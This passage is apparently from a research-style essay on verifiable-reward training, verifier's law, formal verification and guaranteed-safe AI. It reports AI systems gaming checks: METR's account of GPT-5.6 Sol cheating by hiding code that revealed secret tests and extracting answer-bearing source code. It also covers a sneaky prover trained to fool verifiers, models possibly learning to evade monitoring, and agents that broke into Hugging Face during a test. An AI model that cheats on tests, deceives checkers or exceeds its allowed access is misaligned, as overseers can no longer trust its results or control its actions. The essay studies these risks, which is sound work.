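The 10-point gain in the last column amounts to only three problems, because the AIME has 30 problems a year. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also finds that hard problems add little to the overall score during training but do the most to extend what a model can solve.

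But a model rarely succeeds on such problems, and under the group-relative formula it learns nothing from eight failed attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by having a teacher write out solutions to 20 problems near the limit of a model's ability before each of three rounds of training. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while standard training lowered it by 0.5. Yue and colleagues could fairly reply that the new ideas came from the teacher.

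Studies of the models' internals haven't settled it either. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied 13 snapshots of a small model during training on school arithmetic. They planted mistakes in its working and trained probes to detect them from its activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every snapshot for the main type of error, so the model's internal signal for a mistake had not improved. But its first-attempt accuracy had risen by only 3.3 points, and the study could have missed an earlier improvement because the first snapshot came after 200 steps. Chen and colleagues saw most of the new problems become solvable early in a run of only 140 steps, though steps differ in size between experiments. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*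 (2026) reports 13 internal features related to reasoning that were absent in the first snapshots and present by the end.

The most plausible reading is that both happen, in proportions that depend on how well the base model already knows the task. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, explains many conflicting findings this way. It cites longer training runs that extended what models could solve on some difficult programming tasks but stalled on others. Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

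If training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, the gains from any one base model will run out, and slower progress later would offset some of today's speed-up. A safety team could also get an early idea of which abilities training will bring out by sampling the base model a few hundred times. Neither conclusion holds if training creates new abilities.

Sharpening can be dangerous by itself, though. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 32 steps, all of which have to succeed. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 3% of its attacks. A second agent might know no more than the first but get each step right 98% of the time, and it would complete about 52%.

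### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei makes a general prediction based on the success of this kind of training. He starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. Wei's law is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how checkable the task is, and that AI will master every task that is solvable and easy to check.

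Wei lists five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many can be checked at once, the score closely follows real quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It can work on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. He also expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at checkable tasks than at others.

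Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar case that November. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he says verifiability is the feature of a task that best predicts whether AI can learn to do it well, because it determines how much a system can practise. To practise, the system must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and get a score for each.

As historical evidence for his law, Wei points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, nearly all of which were easy to check. He also says that hard-to-check benchmarks rarely become popular, so the record shows that AI does well on checkable tasks but not how much worse it does on others. Easy checking is also not enough for a model to learn a task. Anyone can check a guessed password at once, but a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one, and a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn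 from. Wei handles this case by limiting the law to solvable tasks, which makes it easier to defend but less informative.

### Attacks are easier to check than alignment

If Wei is even roughly right, the order in which AI acquires abilities will depend partly on how easy they are to check. That order may not be a good one. It is much easier to check whether an AI has broken into a test server than whether an alignment method will still work in a stronger model, so AI may become good at hacking before it becomes good at alignment research.

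| Wei's condition | Breaking into a test server | Testing an alignment method for a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on success | The attacker obtained a hidden file or did not | Researchers disagree about what would count |
| Fast checking | Often seconds | Impossible until the stronger model exists |
| Many checks at once | On as many copies of the server as needed | Every strong model costs a great deal to train |
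| Score follows quality | Closely | A model may behave well only while being tested |
| Degrees of success | Number of steps completed | No accepted scale |

Some dangerous skills are harder to practise than hacking. Testing whether a modified biological virus spreads more easily takes laboratory experiments, each of which lasts days or weeks and needs materials and skilled people. Parts of cyber defence are also easy to check, such as whether a repair blocks a known attack. But no quick test can show that there is no other way in.

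Some safety researchers expect that people will be able to check AI's work on alignment even if they couldn't have done it themselves. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a forum post, disputes this. Its author thinks that most household items, from keyboards to refrigerators, have flaws that would have been worth paying to avoid. Buyers miss these flaws because they don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. An alignment proposal written by an AI could also have flaws that reviewers don't know to look for, and these would be even harder to find if the AI were trying to hide them.

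### Two rates of progress

Progress has been very fast on tasks that can be checked automatically. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models a set of hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

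The institute's larger tests simulate attacks on small company networks by an attacker who already has initial access. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Neither network had active defenders.

These estimates are rough. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and most of the task times are experts' guesses. The newest models solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the set can hardly measure their abilities. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which probably makes the estimates too low. Without the limit, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate an estimate.

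Alignment has no comparable curve. The earlier cases include only scattered results, such as how often AI auditors found a planted motive. These results show that the problems are unsolved, but they don't measure the rate of progress.

The two records can't prove that verifiable rewards caused the difference, because the developers of the tested models also used larger base models, more computing power and better tools over the same period, and AISI's figures don't separate these effects. Companies also put far more money into programming than into alignment. They can sell programming ability, which also overlaps heavily with hacking. Without a good measure of alignment, any progress on it would go unnoticed.

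DeepSeek's two training stages are better evidence of cause, because they let us compare the same model before and after. The survey also reports that reasoning learnt from verifiable rewards helps much less with general questions than with checkable ones. So the training probably makes progress more uneven, but nobody can say how much of the gap between hacking and alignment it causes.

### Eleven hours or 270

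A verifier can also pass work that should fail. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the length of programming task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated so much that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
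| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range of the tests |

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. The highest of three estimates of what Sol can do is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measure.

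The low figure may be the fairest estimate of how much ordinary programming Sol can do while following instructions. It is a less useful measure of danger, because accessing files that someone meant to keep secret is itself a hacking skill.

The same thing can happen during training, where it also shapes the next version of the model. Suppose that of eight answers to a programming task, two are sound, two pass the tests by cheating and four fail. A verifier that only runs the tests passes four answers and gives each an advantage of 1. If a detector catches both cheats, the sound answers get 1.73 and the cheats get −0.58. If it catches only the more obvious cheat, the other gets the same advantage as the sound answers (1.29), and the model learns to cheat in less obvious ways.

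METR was somewhat reassured by how easy Sol's misbehaviour was to see. It thought that OpenAI's monitoring would probably have found worse tendencies too, and it approved of the company's policy of not training against the chain of thought. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learnt to avoid detection. Outsiders can't rule this out by testing a model before its release, because they would need deep access to the developer's systems. (OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's report, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.) So a clean record on checkable tasks is weak evidence that a system is trustworthy, and it may become weaker as models improve.

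### Rewarding the steps, and readers

Two earlier lines of research tried to use verification for more than getting correct answers. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the full paper behind the process supervision result mentioned earlier, compared two reward models. One was trained on about 800,000 steps in mathematical solutions, which people had labelled as right, wrong or neutral. The other was trained only on whether final answers were correct. Each model then picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the other.

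The method that checked the reasoning also performed better, so it benefited both safety and ability. But the researchers used the reward model only to choose between finished solutions. Training a model against it is a harder test, because the model can then learn to produce steps that score well without being correct. Guo and colleagues declined to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored steps or outcomes, because in their experience models exploited them during large-scale training. Retraining the reward models to keep up would also have required too many resources. The 500 problems became the standard benchmark MATH-500, and R1, trained on reasoning tasks with nothing more refined than an answer key, solved 97.3% of them at the first attempt.

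The other line was about readers. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, which OpenAI published in 2024, found that training a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems could make its solutions harder for people to check. The researchers therefore had models play a game:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns to write correct solutions that convince the verifier.
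3. The prover also learns to play a sneaky role, in which it writes wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
4. The verifier trains on the new solutions, and the game repeats.

Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time became better at judging the helpful solutions, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgements. They became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, so the same training also made the prover better at deceiving people. A prover trained this way was less accurate than one trained only for correctness.

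DeepSeek made the same trade-off on a small scale when it rewarded its model for sticking to one language, which slightly reduced performance but made the text easier for people to read. It is encouraging that a company accepted this voluntarily. But a language reward shapes how the reasoning looks, and neither it nor the game shows whether the reasons a model writes down are its real ones.

### Better verifiers for harder work

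If AI gets good at whatever is easy to check, researchers could try to make safety work easier to check. Wei notes that people can change how easy a task is to check. Reading a program to see if it works is tedious, but after writing a good set of tests once, somebody can check any number of programs in seconds.

A general verifier for hard-to-check work would do little to correct the imbalance. A reliable verifier for research plans, for example, would help train an AI that does alignment research, but it would equally help train one that designs stronger models. Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people at any task that a verifier can evaluate, and they say a lack of reliable rewards may hold back progress on other tasks. That lack currently slows AI progress in areas such as strategy and managing long projects, which include some of the most worrying abilities. A general verifier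 would remove the obstacle in all these areas, and companies have strong commercial reasons to build one.

Such graders would probably be unreliable at first, since most would be language models. The survey warns that as a reward becomes less independent of the model it trains, the measured gains depend more on exploitable weaknesses in the evaluator. Good presentation can't make a wrong mathematical answer correct, but it could raise the score a grader gives a research plan. A developer might then get plans that mostly just sound better, and rely on them.

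Automatic checks for narrow safety tasks are more promising. Anthropic's researchers knew which motive they had planted in their test model, so they could automatically score any number of attempts by AI auditors to find it. With a few hundred such models, a developer could train auditors by the method used to teach R1 mathematics. This skill would be more useful for inspecting AI systems than for building stronger ones, although someone could also use the auditors to train a model that evades them.

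The main doubt is whether planted faults resemble natural ones. An auditor could become excellent at finding the motives researchers thought of and still miss one nobody had imagined. Researchers could partly test this by training auditors on some kinds of fault and testing them on others, including natural faults that developers found by other means, such as the mistranslated training data behind Claude's replies in Russian. A funder who wants verification to reduce risk would do better to pay for answer keys of this kind than for a general grader, which companies will pay for anyway.

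## Machine-checked proofs and AI systems with safety guarantees

A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, so the program can pass and still be wrong. A proof assistant can establish that a program does what it should on every input. Some researchers want AI systems, or at least the software around them, to meet that standard before anyone relies on them. But the result of a proof check is also an excellent training signal, and developers have used it to make AI better at mathematics.

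### A pump that passes its proof

Suppose an infusion pump receives two limits on a patient's dose, one from the doctor and one from the manufacturer, and has to use the lower one. The program needs a single line:

lower(a, b) = a if a ≤ b, and otherwise b

A specification states exactly what a program must achieve. This one requires a dose that is never above either limit:

lower(a, b) ≤ a and lower(a, b) ≤ b

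The proof has two cases. If a ≤ b, the program returns a, which is no greater than a or b. Otherwise b is smaller than a, and the program returns b, which is no greater than either. These cases cover every pair of numbers, which no amount of testing could do. In the proof assistant Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the steps. If the kernel and the basic axioms are sound, a proof the kernel accepts can be trusted no matter who wrote it.

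Now suppose someone replaces the program with one that always returns 0. Zero is never above either limit, so Lean will also accept a proof that this program meets the specification, even though the patient gets no medicine. The proof is correct, but the specification should also have required the result to equal one of the two limits. Even with that condition, the proof wouldn't reveal that the doctor's limit was in milligrams and the manufacturer's in micrograms. Lean checks the program only against the specification, so people have to find what the specification omits.

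### Bounding the chance of harm

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone can't give enough confidence in very capable AI. It cites ChatGPT, which was evaluated for months before its release but had its safeguards bypassed by users within a day. It also considers a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure. This suggests that the car probably fails less than once per million miles, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of covering that distance without one. The estimate could also stop holding if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars.

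They would rather have something like the theory that made bridges safe. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. For AI, they propose three components that together provide a guarantee:

| Component | What it provides | Example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, including the uncertainties | How the drug builds up in patients of different weights |
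| Safety specification | A mathematical description of which effects are acceptable | The level in the blood stays below a toxic threshold |
| Verifier | A guarantee that the system meets the specification within the world model | A proof that covers every patient the model allows |

The guarantee can be a proof that the system meets its specification for all inputs, or an upper limit on the probability that it breaks the specification. Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimate of that limit that becomes more reliable with more computation. They want society to decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally by collective deliberation. The world model should include every future effect that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more outcomes than could really happen, as a precaution.

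The guarantee can only be as good as the model. Let ε be the chance of harm if the world behaves as the model allows, and δ the chance that it doesn't. Then

chance of harm ≤ ε + δ

A proof might bring ε down to one in a million. But if there is a 1% chance (δ) that the model left out something important, the guarantee only limits the total risk to about 1%. No proof can supply δ, so people have to estimate it from evidence and judgement, much as they do now.

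### A proof from a system nobody trusts

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that people could demand safety proofs even from AI systems they can't understand. This is possible because finding a proof can take an enormous search, while checking one is quick and mechanical:

1. People write down the world model and the specification.
2. A powerful AI proposes an action, with a proof that the action meets the specification.
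3. A simple program that people have examined thoroughly checks the proof.
4. The action goes ahead only if the proof passes.

Under this scheme the AI can remain completely opaque, whereas most of the other cases try to make the system's reasoning or internals readable. Tegmark and Omohundro call such proofs the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI (AI with general abilities at or above the human level). That may be true in the narrow sense that nothing weaker than a proof is a guarantee, but it doesn't show that anyone can obtain the proofs.

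The check will stop an AI that makes honest mistakes. An AI with harmful goals is harder to stop, because it could search for a plan that satisfies the specification but does damage the specification doesn't cover. More capable AIs will be better at finding such plans, so the most capable systems, which people understand least, need the most complete specifications.

### Harm, physics and other people

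*On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects several doubts about provable safety. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who pointed out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. He also suspected that any design that could be proved safe would need infeasible amounts of computation. The paper also cites the view that hard guarantees are impossible for fallible systems that keep adapting in an unpredictable environment.

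Changes in physics are probably the smallest part of the problem. Tegmark and Omohundro's most doubtful claim is that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems. If an AI advises a central bank to close a failing lender, the outcome depends on how millions of depositors react, partly to the advice itself, and nobody has a model of those reactions that could support a proof.

Harm is also hard to define, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general. They suggest defining harm separately for each setting, or using several specifications at once to allow for doubt about which is right. That could work for the pump, because doctors already know the toxic threshold, but there is no such threshold for an AI that advises a government.

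Engineers can prove that some physical systems will settle into a desired state by finding a Lyapunov function. This function assigns each state a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl, that is zero at the desired state and falls at every step until then. Suppose a controller halves the error x in a room's temperature every minute. The function V(x) = x² then falls to a quarter of its value each minute, because (x/2)² = x²/4. This algebra is easy to check, and it proves that the error shrinks toward zero from any starting temperature. For more complicated systems, researchers train neural networks to find such functions. The proofs still depend on the equations used to model the system, and the equation for the room doesn't account for changes such as an open window.

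The most convincing reply is to prove narrower claims, about things like programs, ciphers and chips. People designed these with written rules, so they can model them far more accurately than a patient or an economy. For example, the specification for an operating system's kernel can require that no program read another's memory without permission. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann cites a project by DARPA, the American military research agency, that used seL4, a small kernel with a machine-checked proof. Components of this kind withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But she adds that the effort of writing such proofs has scaled poorly with system size.

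None of this makes an AI system trustworthy. A verified kernel won't stop an attacker who has stolen a password, and a proof that doesn't cover timing won't rule out leaks through a chip's response times. But verified software could help contain AI agents. A proof that a test environment passes traffic only to listed addresses would be useful to companies like OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

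### How a British funder changed its mind

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, is testing these ideas in a programme that Dalrymple started and Ammann now directs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the programme's budget as £59 million. The work began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027.

According to Ammann, the original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, such as balancing an electricity grid. This would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions. But AI then improved faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers came to look less likely. ARIA adds that high-risk AI became openly available, which the programme's designers had thought might not happen.

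In late 2025 ARIA cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research and moved its £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple says he had come to expect many of the abilities the programme needed to arrive soon by default. ARIA later dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and chose cybersecurity as its main application. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In its 2026 call for proposals, ARIA sought teams to attack verified systems as well as teams to build them, which is a sensible way to find out what the specifications missed.

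In effect, the programme has moved from making powerful AI safe to making other systems harder to attack. The new goal is more modest but also more robust, because a verified firewall protects a power station even if no AI developer agrees to use a gatekeeper.

The results so far are mostly preparatory. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test systems.

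Cancelling the machine-learning phase made sense on the question of timing, since there is little point in funding abilities that companies will develop anyway. The same question is more awkward for the tools, because ARIA will release them as open source and Dalrymple wants frontier laboratories to use them to improve their models' formal reasoning. He says both sides will benefit, because better models will make the tools more valuable. He also expects a proof kernel's feedback to be much harder to exploit in training than a test suite's, because a proof has to cover all cases. This is right, but a model could still exploit a weak specification, as in the example of the pump that always returns 0.

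### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, shows how well this kind of feedback works. It follows AlphaZero, the company's earlier program that taught itself chess and Go. A partly finished proof takes the place of the position on the board, and each step in the proof is a move. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the method in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. In outline, it works like this:

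1. A system based on Google's Gemini model translates about 1 million written problems into about 80 million statements in Lean.
2. AlphaProof searches for a proof of a statement, and Lean checks what it finds.
3. When Lean accepts a proof, reinforcement learning makes the choices that led to it more likely.
4. The improved system tries further statements, including ones that were too hard before.

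The 80 million automatic translations must include many that don't match the original problem. This hardly matters for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement, and Lean can still correctly check a proof of it. A mistranslation causes harm only when someone relies on the theorem to mean what the original problem meant. This makes training AI to find proofs much easier than using proofs to make AI safe.

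Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together matched a silver medallist's score by solving four of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school pupils. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem in the competition. According to a press release from Nature Asia, AlphaProof's designers noted that it has limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

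### From competitions to 722 manuscripts

General language models soon went further. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents results by an early version of GPT-6 Astra on long-standing open problems. OpenAI estimated that finding the ten solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then used the same model to write up the arguments, and the model later formalised them.

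On 8 September the company announced that another unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, after giving the model about 4,000 problems. On average, each result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* relays a report that nearly every result came from one agent responding to one prompt, whereas the Navier–Stokes work had used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing.

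About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 700 AI-generated mathematical works came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mathematicians can check these proofs without trusting OpenAI or having access to the model.

Errors soon turned up in the remaining manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious. Of 30 manuscripts in or near his field, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean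 proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

Even a flawless proof may be useless to a reader. One mathematician called some of the texts AI slop, and another said a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Later that month OpenAI claimed a partial result on another Millennium problem, about Yang–Mills theory in physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so outsiders could neither understand nor check it.

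### A certificate for a different proof

The Navier–Stokes result came with a Lean proof that doesn't match the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that one bound in the written proof depends on four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. For another bound, the Lean code proves something different by a different argument.

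Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the proof used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead. At x = 0 that gives −1, whereas the original expression gives 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Anyone told only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the faulty argument was sound.

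They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but mathematicians who want to build on a step in the written paper still have to check that step themselves.

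The same gap would matter more in a safety claim. A company might announce in plain English that its agents can't reach the internet and publish a proof that Lean accepts, but the proof might cover only one of the routes an agent could take. To find out, a regulator would have to read the formal statement, or pay someone who can, and compare it with the announcement. Ammann makes a related point about contracts and regulation, that people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to believe it is about the system in question.

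### Does skill at proof carry over?

If training on proofs also made models better at planning, persuasion or research strategy, work on proof assistants would speed up the development of many dangerous abilities. Indirect evidence suggests that most of the transfer has instead been from general reasoning to proof.

OpenAI says that in July 2025 an experimental model solved five of the six problems in that year's Olympiad and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. According to the company's account in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without a proof assistant or other tools, and three former medallists marked them. OpenAI also says that it was a general reasoning model with no special training for the competition, and that the same reinforcement learning system helped to train an agent for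 everyday computer tasks and a model that came second in a programming contest.

AlphaProof, by contrast, only proves statements in Lean. DeepSeek's R1 also got much better at mathematics in its first stage of training, but not much better at general requests. Skill with Lean probably transfers best to programming, and so to hacking, because a Lean proof is a kind of program.

Proof assistants could still speed up general progress by removing a shortage of graders. The mathematician Terence Tao had doubted that AI would reach Olympiad standard so soon, partly because nobody could hire enough people to mark long proofs during training. Lean can check any number of them. But OpenAI's 2025 result suggests that companies have found other ways to overcome the shortage, so public funding for proof tools probably advances general reasoning only a little.

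### Hardened software and stronger attacks

Verified software is the clearest safety benefit in this case, because it would protect people whether the attacker is a criminal, a state or an AI system acting on its own. Ammann thinks AI could make proofs practical for large systems, which have long taken too much effort to verify. The mathematical results make this plausible. Proofs about software usually need less ingenuity than research mathematics, but they are much longer and need repair whenever the software changes, which suits AI because it doesn't tire. AI also adds to the work, though, because agents write code quickly and much of it will come with no proof. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line program by itself, a job that would have taken a person between 2 and 17 weeks.

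Verifying only some of a system's programs may protect it less than it seems to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a water company has 20 programs exposed to the internet, and an attacker who breaks any one of them gets in. Verified programs have no usable flaws. For each unverified program, an ordinary attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding a usable flaw, and an attacker with better AI has a 30% chance. The attacker's chance of getting in is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for each program and n is the number still unverified.

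| Programs verified | Ordinary attacker gets in | Attacker with better AI gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 15 of 20 | 41% | 83% |
| 19 of 20 | 10% | 30% |
| 20 of 20 | 0% | 0% |

If the company verifies three quarters of its programs while attackers acquire the better AI, its risk only falls from 88% to 83%. Most of the protection comes from verifying the last few programs. That is a reason to verify the points that all traffic has to pass through, since one verified component there could shield many unverified ones behind it. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration is a verified firewall for connections over the open internet, which power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use instead of dedicated wires.

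The search for proofs can also help attackers directly. A proof may fail because some input makes the program misbehave, and the tools that ARIA is funding are meant to find such counterexamples. Developers can use them to repair the program, but attackers can run the same search on open-source code to find weaknesses. Similarly, a model that can prove an encryption scheme secure might also find a flaw that breaks it. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists lattice cryptography among the fields where OpenAI says Astra produced new results, and much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers is based on lattice problems.

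Defenders have an advantage before release because they can run these searches on their own code first. They are at a disadvantage once software is in use, since an attacker can exploit a weakness the day it is discovered, while a repair has to reach every machine. AI companies will keep improving proof search for their own reasons, but they have much less reason to write specifications for water pumps or replace the controllers in an old treatment plant. A funder who wants AI's skill at proof to favour defence would do the most good by paying for that work.
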